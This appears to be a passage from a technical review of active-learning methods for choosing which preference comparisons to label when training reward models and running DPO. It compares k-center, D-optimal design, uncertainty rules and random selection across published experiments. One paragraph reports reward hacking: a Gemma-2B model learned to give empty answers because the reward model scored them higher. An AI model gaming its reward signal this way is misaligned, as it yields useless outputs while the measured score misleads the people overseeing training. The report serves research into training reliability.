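That calculation is for data that already have answers. When people still have to supply the labels, computation is a smaller share of the cost. *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a selection method that took 19 hours on one graphics processor for about 99,000 examples with images, which costs far less than a thousand human labels at $0.67 each. The cost of selection matters more when an AI judge supplies labels for a few cents each, or when the selection rule has to score new answers in every round.

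### A recent test in direct preference optimization

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to active selection. Its experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO). In each round, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, a selection method chose pairs of answers, an AI judge picked the better answer in each pair, and the model trained on those choices.

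The active method used Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which filters prompts by entropy and then filters pairs by the gap in implied score. Random selection drew pairs uniformly, with the same labelling budget.

The language models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the number before the B is the size in billions of parameters. The prompts came from 10,000-item samples of Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness datasets and of UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The judges were a weak reward model built on DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork-Reward-V2, a safety reward model called Beaver, and three sizes of GPT-5.

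Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's (the win rate), and how much accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks. They ran each setting three times. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge, though many of the differences were within the variation between runs. The table shows some of the results.

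| Data, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 93% | 82% | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
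| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

A high win rate can be worthless when the judge is a reward model. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to none, while the win rate rose above 70%. The model had learned to give empty answers because the judge scored them higher.

Active selection did best in fragile settings of this kind. On the harmlessness data, random selection led to large average losses in benchmark accuracy for Gemma-2B under both Beaver and DeBERTa, and for Llama-3.2-3B under DeBERTa. Active selection prevented almost all of the loss. The variation between runs suggests that only some runs collapsed. For Gemma-2B under Beaver, the numbers are consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing.

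This protection was unreliable. Under DeBERTa on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed with active selection but not with random selection. Under Skywork on the same data, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average with either method. Across all 27 combinations, average losses that large occurred six times with random selection and three times with active selection. With three runs each, this is weak evidence that active selection makes training more stable.

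It also took about 20 times as long as random selection. A cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds when pairs were chosen at random.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a well-pretrained model needs little guidance and that its own answers already make informative pairs. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also used the version of the rule that includes the entropy step, which had given Muldrew and colleagues no consistent gain.

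The experiment is only indirect evidence on whether diverse prompts make better reward models, because it didn't test a diversity rule and DPO doesn't train a separate reward model. It tested an uncertainty rule, on models with no more than 7 billion parameters. The result does show that a rule that beat random selection in 2024 can fail to beat it with newer models and other judges.

### Retests on images

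A similar reversal had already happened in image classification. Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019), in *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, re-implemented several recent selection methods and found them barely better than random selection. The results also depended heavily on training details such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

Munjal and colleagues, whose 25-run comparison found no significant advantage for any rule, also looked at why apparent gains disappear. In one test on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the images labelled, k-center reached 78.8% accuracy and random selection 77.3%. When they changed only the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, the scores became 84.0% and 84.1%. Strong regularization, which discourages overfitting, also made up for having half as many labels. A network trained with it on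 a random 20% of the labels reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for one trained without it on a random 40%.

Another test used a starting set in which some classes were much rarer than others, where a diversity rule might be expected to help. Random selection had the highest average accuracy in the first two rounds. A 2022 benchmark of core-set methods, which *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) quotes, also concluded that random selection "is still a strong baseline".

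Many selection rules have settings that someone must choose in advance, such as the distance at which two items stop counting as similar. *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?* (2023) found that on eight benchmark problems, most rules often did worse than random selection when the best setting was unknown. A researcher can try several settings on a data set that already has labels and report the best, but a developer has to buy a new set of labels for each setting.

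Most of these tests used other kinds of data, and many of the image networks were trained from scratch. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, whose embeddings may give a diversity rule better distances between prompts.

### Random and diverse subsets for instruction tuning

Studies of instruction tuning are more relevant because they test rules for selecting diverse prompts on text. Instruction tuning trains a language model on prompts paired with good answers, so researchers must choose which prompts to get answers for. The results may not carry over fully to comparisons, which have noisier labels.

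In *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025) hid the answers in two data sets and revealed them only for the selected prompts. They then trained Llama-2-7B and tested it on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBH, a set of reasoning problems.

| Rule | MMLU, 20,000 of 90,000 prompts | BBH, 20,000 of 90,000 prompts | MMLU, 3,000 of 13,500 prompts |
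|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.7 | 38.4 | 33.3 |
| k-center | 45.8 | 38.7 | 33.6 |
| DPP | 45.6 | 40.7 | 31.0 |
| Equal numbers from each task | 45.8 | 39.0 | 33.6 |
| More from tasks with low model confidence | 47.9 | 40.0 | 39.7 |
| All prompts | 48.9 | 40.0 | 35.3 |

K-center and random selection performed almost equally well. The DPP did better on BBH and worse in the last column, but it also used the model's confidence, so its lead on BBH may not come from diversity alone. Selecting equal numbers of prompts from each task guarantees that rare tasks appear, but it did little better than random selection. Selecting a minimum number from every task and the rest where the model was least confident produced the clearest gains on MMLU.

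The study also shows that a method's settings can determine whether it beats random selection. Facility location chooses prompts so that each item in the pool is as similar as possible to at least one chosen prompt. With 30,000 prompts, it scored 45.3 on MMLU with one setting of its similarity measure and 46.9 with another, compared with 46.3 for random selection.

In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) found more evidence in favour of diversity. They chose 10,000 examples from three chat data sets and combined two tests of answer quality into one standardized score. With LLaMA-3-8B, k-center scored 1.31 and random selection 1.20, while a rule that rejects examples too close to those already chosen scored 1.05. With Qwen-2.5-7B, k-center scored 1.45 and random selection 0.87, the lowest of the five rules applied to the full pool. The Qwen figures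 average only two runs, but the gap between k-center and random selection is large.

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports that using a determinantal point process (DPP) to choose reference questions worked only slightly better than choosing them uniformly at random. The questions were for a related task, estimating how likely a model's answers are to be right.

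### Weak baselines, clean pools and large budgets

Supporters of selection can answer much of this evidence. Early papers may have trained their random baselines poorly, but later ones have often compared random selection with weak selection methods. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) finds that random selection is competitive with five selection rules and often better than all of them, but all five choose examples by difficulty and none selects for variety. Four of the six selection methods that Ivison and colleagues used to choose 326,000 examples scored below a random sample balanced by source, but these methods mostly favor examples that are difficult or resemble the target tasks.

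Random selection also benefits from earlier cleaning of the pool. Yang and colleagues removed short and mostly non-English examples before testing any selection rule. When they built 10,000-example sets from only 100 distinct examples, the LLaMA score fell to −1.35, so a random sample from a pool full of duplicates could do badly.

Ivison and colleagues used a pool in which two sources supplied most of the examples. A plain random sample of 326,000 examples gave an average score of 44.5, while drawing equally from every source gave 47.5. Most of the gain was in chat and programming, but the score on multilingual questions fell from 55.3 to 50.7. With a newer pool and a newer model, balancing the sources made almost no difference (74.7 against 74.6). Balanced sampling is a simple diversity rule that needs only a record of where each prompt came from.

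Removing near-duplicates can help much more. Sun and colleagues tested this on instructions with images. A random 5% of the data gave 93.0% of the full set's performance, while a 5% sample chosen by a method that removes near-duplicates gave 99.5%. Nearly half of that gap came from one benchmark, and another method meant to ensure diversity reached only 86.1%. Random selection also scored lower with 15% of the data than with 10%, so differences of a point or two mean little.

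Finally, many of the tests used budgets so large that selection could make little difference. Arabelly and colleagues selected 22% to 50% of their main pool. A random half of a pool contains, on average, half of the items that any other rule would choose. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, most methods had levelled off by half the data. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from the best methods for matching examples to a target task shrank as budgets grew. A developer with 100,000 prompts and money for 2,000 verdicts can label only 2% of the pool, far less than the share at which k-center and random selection performed about the same.

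## Head-to-head tests of selection rules on reward models

Only a few experiments compare selection rules by training reward models on equal numbers of labels. Together they cover k-center selection, D-optimal design and several uncertainty rules, but no single study includes all three. The source of the labels also matters, because a rule that does well with an AI judge's labels may do worse with human labels.

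### k-center on a tenth of the data

In the most direct test of k-center, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) compared reward models trained on 10% subsets of four preference datasets. SHP has 385,000 human preferences, while Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow each have between 61,000 and 100,000 synthetic ones. For each subset, they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with the Bradley-Terry loss and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

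The k-center method that Qi and colleagues tested, DiverseEvol, comes from instruction tuning and measures distance with the current model's embeddings. They also tested ZIP, which increases variety without embeddings by building a set of texts that compresses as little as possible, since repeated phrases and patterns compress well. SDPO favours comparisons with a large gap between the two answers' scores and little uncertainty about those scores. The difficulty rule, which is their own, favours small gaps.

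| Selection rule | SHP | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.8 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 71.2 |
| k-center | 69.5 | 73.6 | 70.6 | 74.9 | 72.2 |
| ZIP | 70.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 76.1 | 73.0 |
| SDPO | 69.2 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 75.2 | 72.3 |
| Difficulty | 70.6 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 73.7 |
| All the data | 70.1 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 74.4 |

k-center beat random selection on all four datasets, by 1.0 point on average, and ZIP beat it by 1.8. k-center's advantage was most consistent on RewardBench's hard chat questions, where it averaged 2.5 points. On reasoning it was sometimes much worse than random, with a deficit of 5.2 points on RLHFlow.

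A one-point advantage is small for this kind of test. RewardBench has roughly 3,000 comparisons, so each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of questions alone. Qi and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs. They also describe their totals as averages of RewardBench's four categories, but the totals don't match the category scores they report. Averaging those category scores still gives k-center a mean advantage of 1.0 point, though its advantage on UltraFeedback disappears.

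Every rule beat random selection on every dataset, which is also odd. SDPO favours large gaps in score and the difficulty rule favours small ones, so they can't both have won by finding the right size of gap. Perhaps all four rules avoid useless comparisons that a random sample includes, or the random subsets may have been worse than usual by chance.

The budgets were too large for k-center to help much with rare prompts. Even the smallest subset had about 6,100 comparisons, and a random sample of that size has only a 0.2% chance of missing a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the pool. A test with a few hundred labels would be a better way to measure whether coverage helps.

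When Qi and colleagues used the same selection rules to train language models by DPO, k-center did worse than random selection on three of the four datasets. Its average length-adjusted win rate was 17.4%, compared with 18.1% for random selection. DPO results, including those of Muldrew and colleagues and of Oh and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence about how well a selection rule works for reward models.

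### Difficulty scores that need the verdict

The difficulty rule produced the 10% subset with the highest average, but a developer can't use it to decide what to label because it requires knowing which answer the judge chose. It uses a language model that has already been through preference training to compute the implied score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. It then keeps the comparisons where this difference is lowest, so negative differences come first.

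Suppose the implied scores of two answers differ by 3. If the judge chose the higher-scoring answer, the difference is +3 and the rule skips the comparison. If the judge chose the other answer, the difference is −3 and the rule puts the comparison at the top of the list. The two cases are identical until the judge decides. Uncertainty sampling would skip both because it uses only the size of the difference.

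Qi and colleagues justify the rule by how large a correction each comparison produces in training. The largest corrections come from negative gaps, but a negative gap can also mean that the label is wrong. Their results on SHP suggest that some of the hardest comparisons are harmful. Training on the hardest 5% gave 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10% and 70.1% for the full dataset. They did not test a random 5% subset, which would have shown how much of the drop came from having fewer labels.

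The rule also benefits from an outside model. Its default scoring model has 8 billion parameters and was trained extensively on preference data, so the chosen subset reflects some of what that model learned from other labels. Random selection and ZIP don't have this advantage. On Anthropic's preference data, the rule scored 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for random selection and 71.1% for using all the data.

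No selection rule matched training on the full dataset in every subject. When trained on all of Skywork, the reward model got 83.5% of the reasoning questions right. The best 10% subset, chosen by k-center, reached 64.2%, and the subset chosen by difficulty reached 61.4%. The difficulty rule's gain on Skywork came largely from hard chat questions, where it scored 78% and random selection scored 64%.

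A developer can apply a related idea before buying any labels. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by how much a reward model's preferences vary across pairs of answers. Training on human labels for the top 10% of prompts gave a better model than training on all of them, and the full-data model needed over six times as much data to reach its peak. This was another DPO experiment, so it doesn't show whether the same prompts would train a better reward model.

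### k-center for a judge that writes out its scores

An earlier study, *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested k-center on new labels with much smaller budgets. Its aim was to train a cheap substitute for GPT as a judge. Llama 2 7B wrote four answers to each of 16,800 prompts, and GPT scored a selected few of these answers from 0 to 5 and explained each score. Chen and colleagues trained a second copy of Llama 2 to imitate these evaluations, used it to score the remaining answers, and paired the best and worst answer to each prompt. They then trained the first copy on about 15,000 such pairs with DPO.

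The trained judge serves as a reward model, but unlike a Bradley-Terry model, it learns from scores for single answers rather than comparisons and outputs its evaluation as text.

Chen and colleagues chose answers for GPT to score either at random or with the greedy k-center algorithm. They tried two versions of k-center, one that measured distance between prompts only and one that used the embedding of the prompt and answer together. The table shows how much the final language model improved on its starting point, in percentage points. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the final model's answers to a reference model's. MMLU is the set of exam questions, with five worked examples included in each prompt.

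| Labels bought | AlpacaEval 2, random | AlpacaEval 2, k-center on prompts | AlpacaEval 2, k-center on prompts and answers | MMLU, random | MMLU, k-center on prompts | MMLU, k-center on prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.54 | −0.83 | −0.90 | −0.04 |
| 1,200 | +1.42 | +0.85 | +0.99 | +0.62 | +0.79 | +1.02 |
| 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.33 | +1.24 | +1.00 | +1.26 | +1.38 |
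| 4,800 | +0.86 | +0.82 | +0.73 | +1.20 | +1.54 | +1.54 |

On AlpacaEval 2 there was no consistent difference, and the spread between runs was about half a point. On MMLU, k-center on prompts and answers beat random selection at every budget, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. When the MMLU questions were asked without worked examples, both versions of k-center were ahead on average, but the results varied more.

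These averages come from nine runs, which started from three separately trained versions of the language model. k-center's advantage on MMLU appeared only when the starting version was strong. It was about as good as random selection or worse when the starting version was weak. Three starting versions are too few to tell whether that pattern is real.

Chen and colleagues' results don't answer the more important question of whether k-center produced a better judge. They expected it to lower the judge's loss on held-out evaluations, but the losses showed no pattern. However, they drew each judge's held-out examples from the answers its own selection rule had chosen. The k-center judges were therefore tested on k-center's more unusual answers and the random judges on typical ones, so the losses can't show which judge was better. A common random test set would have settled the question. Without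 one, the evidence for k-center here is a small gain in exam scores two training steps later.

### D-optimal design with an AI judge

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules but did not include k-center. Two were versions of weighted D-optimal design, one using only the candidates for the current batch and the other also using the labels already collected. The other six were random selection, unweighted D-optimal design, entropy sampling, BatchBALD, the largest predicted gap in score, and a method they call "Coreset". That method is the weighted core-set for logistic regression, which has little in common with k-center apart from the name.

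The test used three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, and batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 comparisons. An existing reward model supplied the labels. The experiment was repeated five times for each setting, with rank correlation and best-of-500 quality as the measures.

Both weighted designs did better than the other rules across models, datasets and batch sizes, and their results varied less from run to run. Their performance improved with smaller batches, while the other rules showed no clear trend with batch size.

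This is the best evidence that diversity and uncertainty work better together than separately. The weighted design beat both the unweighted one, which lacks only the factor $p(1-p)$, and entropy sampling, which uses only $p$. Shen and colleagues don't say how the losing rules ranked, and with five runs and unstable training, small differences between them would mean little. So the experiment doesn't show whether diversity alone beats random selection.

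In a small example from the same paper, the true reward had two peaks in a plane, and the rules selected 200 comparisons among 1,000 random points in each of four rounds. Entropy sampling mostly compared points with similar rewards. Unweighted D-optimal design and the core-set method compared widely scattered points, whether or not their rewards were close. The weighted design also spread out its comparisons, but often compared many points with the same one, which ties their scores to a common reference.

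Their version of D-optimal design differs from the greedy algorithm in a way that affects what it selects. It starts with all 20,000 candidates in the information matrix $M$, gives each a weight $w_i$ of 1, and computes how quickly the determinant would fall if that weight were reduced:

$$\frac{\partial\log\det M}{\partial w_i}=p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i^\top M^{-1}z_i$$

It then takes the comparisons with the largest values, all at once. Suppose 990 candidates have the difference vector $(1,0)$, ten have $(0,1)$, and all are equally unpredictable. Each common one gets a value of 1/990 and each rare one 1/10, so a batch of ten contains only rare ones. The D-optimal batch would have five of each. The shortcut therefore favours unusual comparisons more strongly than D-optimal design does, which may be part of why smaller batches helped.

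This result also seems to conflict with that of Liu, Shi and Sun, who found that the weighted choice of comparisons did slightly worse than random selection on human ratings. One likely reason is that Shen and colleagues had fewer dimensions relative to the number of labels. They apply the design to the last hidden layer of a small network, which has 64 dimensions, so one batch of 500 gives almost eight labels per dimension, while Liu, Shi and Sun had fewer than two. Shen and colleagues also used labels from an AI judge rather than from people, which may matter as well. Nobody has repeated their test with human labels to separate the two explanations.

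The experiment mostly tests how to choose which answers to compare. It is weaker evidence about which prompts to include, because every rule had to choose from 500 prompts that Shen and colleagues drew at random from a pool of 40,000 in each round. A kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the pool has a 39% chance of appearing in such a draw. About ten such prompts would appear over twenty rounds, and a diversity rule could pick them out then, but it could never search the whole pool for them. Doubling the draw to 1,000 prompts made little difference to any rule.

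### Human verdicts, early and late

Zhao and Jun compared selection rules using the human labels already recorded in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They froze a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, trained a linear head on its embeddings, and added labels in batches of 50. They averaged accuracy on held-out comparisons over 50 runs, each with a new random split of the data.

Their own rule, which subtracts the size of the estimated score difference from the half-width of its confidence interval, faced five others:

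- random selection
- uncertainty sampling
- a rule that takes the comparison with the widest interval
- D-optimal design
- selective sampling, which goes through the comparisons in random order and takes the first whose lower confidence bound is below a threshold.

The paper's own rule had the highest accuracy throughout. D-optimal design did well with few labels but then almost stopped improving. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but ended with about the same accuracy as the paper's rule. This pattern makes sense because early predictions are too poor to guide uncertainty sampling, while D-optimal design keeps spreading its labels and later uses many of them on comparisons whose outcome is already clear.

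Zhao and Jun instead attribute the stall to D-optimal design not using the labels it has collected. But the formula they give for it includes the weight $p(1-p)$, computed from the current estimate, which depends on those labels. Either they ran the unweighted version, in which case their explanation is right and the formula is wrong, or they ran the weighted version and the stall has another cause. Which version they ran matters when comparing their result with Shen and colleagues', where the weighted version did best.

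For selective sampling, Zhao and Jun defined every difference vector as the chosen answer minus the rejected one, so a low bound could mean that the model scored the rejected answer higher. A developer couldn't apply the rule in this form, because it requires the label before the comparison has been labelled. The rule may also have filled the training set with mislabelled comparisons, which would explain why it did badly.

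Zhao and Jun's rule performed well even though each comparison had only one recorded label. Its theory assumes that it can request repeated labels on a close comparison, but here it could only move on to similar ones.

In a second test, Zhao and Jun used the reward models to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. They scored the choices using two larger reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They measured their method's improvement over each rival as a share of the rival's gain over a random choice. If a random answer scored 0, a rival's choice 10 and their own choice 10.5, the improvement would be 5%.

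On average, Zhao and Jun's rule did better than all five rivals, at three label budgets and with both judges. The improvement was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design. Some of the confidence intervals included zero, so at those budgets the rules may have been equally good. Because every comparison was with Zhao and Jun's rule, the results are a poor guide to whether D-optimal design beat random selection.

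Their last experiment shows how uncertainty sampling can fail when it ignores diversity. They built 100 artificial comparisons with 15 features. Sixty were easy, with true score differences between 0.61 and 1.00. The other forty were nearly tied, with differences between about 0.045 and 0.09, and apart from their scores, these forty all varied along one shared direction. The near-ties also had difference vectors only 0.15 long. Information grows with the square of that length, so labeling a near-tie gave about 2% as much information as labeling an equally unpredictable comparison with a difference vector of length 1.

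Uncertainty sampling selected the near-ties for labeling because their predictions were closest to 50%. Those labels gave a lot of information about the direction the near-ties shared and little about other directions. After 10,048 labels, and again after 20,000, uncertainty sampling had distinguished far fewer score differences from zero than any other rule. A version of Zhao and Jun's round-based algorithm did best.

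The example is extreme, and measuring accuracy instead might make uncertainty sampling look better, because a model can correctly predict the winner of an easy comparison while its confidence interval is still wide. But the cause of the failure is realistic. If judges often disagree about one kind of prompt, such as poems, a rule that selects only for predictions near 50% can keep choosing poems to label.

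### Large predicted gaps

Some of the strongest recent results come from rules that favour clear differences between answers. Melikidze and colleagues tested only the choice of answer pair. They compared random pairs and existing selection methods with two new rules that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. The first draws two plausible sets of scores from the reward model, then takes the best answer under one set and the worst under the other. The second takes the pair in which one answer would beat the other most decisively under the plausible scores most favourable to it.

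Reward models trained on these pairs scored higher on RewardBench 2 than those trained on random pairs or on the most uncertain pairs, averaged over four sets of prompts. Across reward modelling and fine-tuning together, the new rules could match or beat the usual ways of building such datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels.

Shen and colleagues found that taking the largest predicted gap did worse than weighted D-optimal design. This appears to conflict with Melikidze and colleagues' result, but the two studies tested different things. Melikidze and colleagues used rules that allow for uncertainty in the scores, and they drew answers from 30 language models of very different ability. A rule that ignores uncertainty and takes the largest gap will often pick pairs whose winner is obvious. Melikidze and colleagues didn't test D-optimal design or any other diversity rule, so their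 result doesn't show which approach would win on the same answers.

### The comparisons nobody has made

The table below covers tests on language reward models that used verdicts from people or AI judges. It leaves out DPO experiments without a separate reward model, and simulations in which the labels came from the same formula that the selection rule assumes. "No test" means no study described so far made the comparison.

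There are no results for determinantal point processes (DPPs), even though the robot experiments gave good reason to try them. k-center has been compared with random selection but not with uncertainty sampling or D-optimal design. Melo and colleagues' rule adds a preference for unfamiliar prompts to an uncertainty score, so its results don't isolate the effect of diversity either. Adding k-center and a DPP to Shen and colleagues' test would fill these gaps fairly cheaply, since it would need no new human labels.

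| Rule | Against random selection | Against uncertainty sampling | Against another diversity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-center | Qi and colleagues, four datasets: better by 1.0 point on average. Chen and colleagues, judge trained on GPT's scores: small gains on exams, none on chat | No test | Qi and colleagues: 0.8 points behind ZIP on average |
| Determinantal point process | No test | No test | No test |
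| Unweighted D-optimal design | Liu, Shi and Sun, human ratings: no clear difference | Shen and colleagues, AI labels: tested, but no winner stated | Shen and colleagues: worse than the weighted design. Liu, Shi and Sun: slightly better than it |
| Weighted D-optimal design | Shen and colleagues, AI labels: better. Liu, Shi and Sun, human ratings: slightly worse | Shen and colleagues, AI labels: better. Zhao and Jun, human verdicts, version unclear: ahead early, behind late | No test against k-center or a DPP |

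## Whether variety is needed in the prompts or in the answers compared

Labeling many different prompts doesn't always give varied information, because each comparison only shows how two answers to the same prompt differ. Some selection rules choose varied prompts and others choose varied pairs of answers, but most tests that compare these rules directly change both at once.

### What cancels in a comparison

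Split the score of an answer into a part that depends only on the prompt and a part that also depends on the answer, so that $r(x,y)=c(x)+v(x,y)$. For two answers to one prompt,

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=v(x,y_1)-v(x,y_2)$$

The term $c(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. A reward model might give every answer to a legal question ten points more than every answer to a cooking question, and comparing answers to the same prompt could not show whether that is right. For a similar reason, Shen and colleagues leave the constant term out of the last layer of their reward model, since it would add the same amount to both answers.

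A small example shows when a second prompt helps. Let $y$ measure how technical an answer is and $x$ how much the reader already knows, and suppose the score difference is

$$(y_1-y_2)(a+bx)$$

Here $a$ is the general taste for technical answers and $b$ is how much that taste changes with the reader's knowledge. Suppose all the labels come from prompts written by beginners, with $x=1$, and they show that $a+b=-2$, so beginners prefer plain answers. Many pairs of $a$ and $b$ fit these labels equally well but give different predictions for experts, for whom $x=3$.

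| $a$ | $b$ | Effect of a more technical answer for beginners | Effect for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| −4 | 2 | −2 | +2 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −6 |

More labels at $x=1$ can't separate these three rows, however varied the answers are, but labels at $x=3$ can. If the labels at $x=3$ show an effect of +2, the second row is right.

The information matrix gives the same result. The difference vector is $(y_1-y_2)(1,x)$, so all comparisons at one prompt lie along one line. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the sums of $p(1-p)(y_1-y_2)^2$ over the comparisons at two prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$. Then

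$$\det M=I_1I_2\,(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The determinant is zero if the two prompts have the same $x$, or if the answers compared at either prompt are equally technical, which makes $I_1$ or $I_2$ zero. Variety in the prompts and variety in the answers multiply, so both are needed.

Prompt variety helps exactly where the prompt changes what makes an answer good. For a quality like not being gibberish, $b$ might be nearly zero. If $b$ were known to be zero, only $I_1+I_2$ would matter and a developer could take all the labels from one prompt. But a reward model usually has to learn that $b$ is zero, which also takes labels on at least two kinds of prompt.

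This is a problem for rules that measure distance between prompt embeddings, because that distance includes differences in topic, length and language, many of which may affect only $c(x)$. Difference vectors avoid most of this problem because subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's removes whatever the two share. They still reflect the prompt where it affects the comparison, since a language model processes the prompt before the answer and each answer's embedding depends on both.

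### The same answers under different prompts

*RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark of cases where $b$ is not zero. Each item has four answers that differ in style, and a language model writes a prompt to suit each one. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a casual, wordier one.

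Two 8-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, from the project that curated 26 million preference pairs, averaged 70% and 68% on this benchmark. An older Skywork model of the same size averaged 65%. A very large set of comparisons therefore doesn't ensure that a reward model learns how the prompt changes the preference. The benchmark's items were built to make this difficult, so the scores don't show how often ordinary prompts change which answer is preferred.

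Each prompt in *RMGAP* also has two paraphrases. If a reward model already understands paraphrase, labeling all three wordings would be nearly redundant, but the legal and teenage versions each need their own labels. An embedding that mostly reflects topic would place all of these prompts close together, as with the vaccine prompts for a child and a doctor, and a diversity rule would probably pick only one to label.

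### A rule that favours new prompts

The best-known evidence for distinct prompts is from 2024. BAL-PM, the method of Melo and colleagues, adds a diversity term to BALD, the score for disagreement within an ensemble. It picks the comparison that maximizes

$$\hat U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\,\hat H(X\cup\{x\})$$

where $\hat U$ is the BALD score, $X$ is the set of prompts already labelled, and $\hat H$ estimates the entropy of that set once $x$ joins it. The entropy is high when the labelled prompts are spread widely through the embedding space. The answers play no part in this second term.

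For choosing the next comparison, the entropy reduces to

$$\log D(x)-\frac1d\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its 13th nearest neighbour, counting both labelled and unlabelled items, so it is large for isolated prompts. $n(x)$ is the number of labelled items within $D(x)/2$ of the prompt. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, so the first labelled neighbour raises it by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3. BAL-PM updates these counts after every pick, so it can avoid near-duplicates within a batch even though the BALD scores stay fixed until the next round.

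The pool was the 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries, which share only about 14,000 prompts. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood on held-out Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which are unlike the pool's prompts. The reduction on Reddit was 31% to 33% with larger language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. With about 24,000 labels, BAL-PM matched a reward model trained on the whole pool.

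Melo and colleagues then removed each term in turn. Without the entropy term, the method is BALD, which did no better than random selection on Reddit. Without the BALD term, it selects prompts only for how spread out they are. Both versions did worse than the full method on both test sets. The method also did much worse when BALD was replaced with plain predictive uncertainty, which includes noise in the labels. Adding the entropy term to two other uncertainty scores improved both.

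These ablations are good evidence that the two terms complement each other. It is harder to tell what the entropy term contributes, because it both favours isolated prompts and penalizes prompts that already have labels.

### How much comes from avoiding repeats

A selection rule can pick the same prompt from this pool repeatedly, with different summaries. BAL-PM filled its batches with distinct prompts for almost the whole run. Random selection rarely repeats a prompt within a batch, but the repeats add up over many batches.

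A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each of the 14,000 prompts has the same number of comparisons, between six and seven. After labelling 24,000 comparisons at random, a developer would have covered about 12,000 prompts, and the other 12,000 labels would be repeats on those same prompts. If the repeats added nothing, labelling 12,000 distinct prompts once each would work as well with half the labels.

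Labelling a prompt again still adds some value because the answers differ. If each repeat is worth a fifth of a label on a new prompt, the 24,000 random labels are worth about 14,400 labels on new prompts. A developer who labels every prompt once before labelling any twice reaches the same value with about 16,000 labels, a saving of 33%. If the reported saving on Reddit applies near the end of the run, avoiding repeats could explain all of it.

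The settings of BAL-PM are consistent with this, because the one that worked best penalizes repeats heavily. In the entropy formula, $d$ should be the number of dimensions in the embedding, but Melo and colleagues tuned it instead, trying values from 4,096 down to 0.5, and chose 1. With $d=4{,}096$, one labelled neighbour would hardly change a prompt's score, whereas with $d=1$ it lowers the score as much as moving the prompt 2.7 times farther from its neighbours would raise it.

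The neighbourhoods are also small. If the 13 neighbours include a prompt's own copies, as the algorithm's description implies, they typically cover only two or three different prompts. The sample of the first batch that Melo and colleagues print is consistent with this, since it has no repeated prompts but a large share of its posts are still about boyfriends and girlfriends.

The missing baseline is one random comparison per prompt, with a second comparison on any prompt only after every prompt has one. It requires no embeddings and no retraining. The paper has several extra baselines, including rules based on how surprising the text is to the language model, but not this one. A companion baseline would run BALD with the same limit of one comparison per prompt. Together they would show where the saving comes from:

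- If one random comparison per prompt matched BAL-PM, the gain would come from avoiding repeats.
- If only the limited version of BALD matched it, uncertainty would matter too, but distances between prompts would not.
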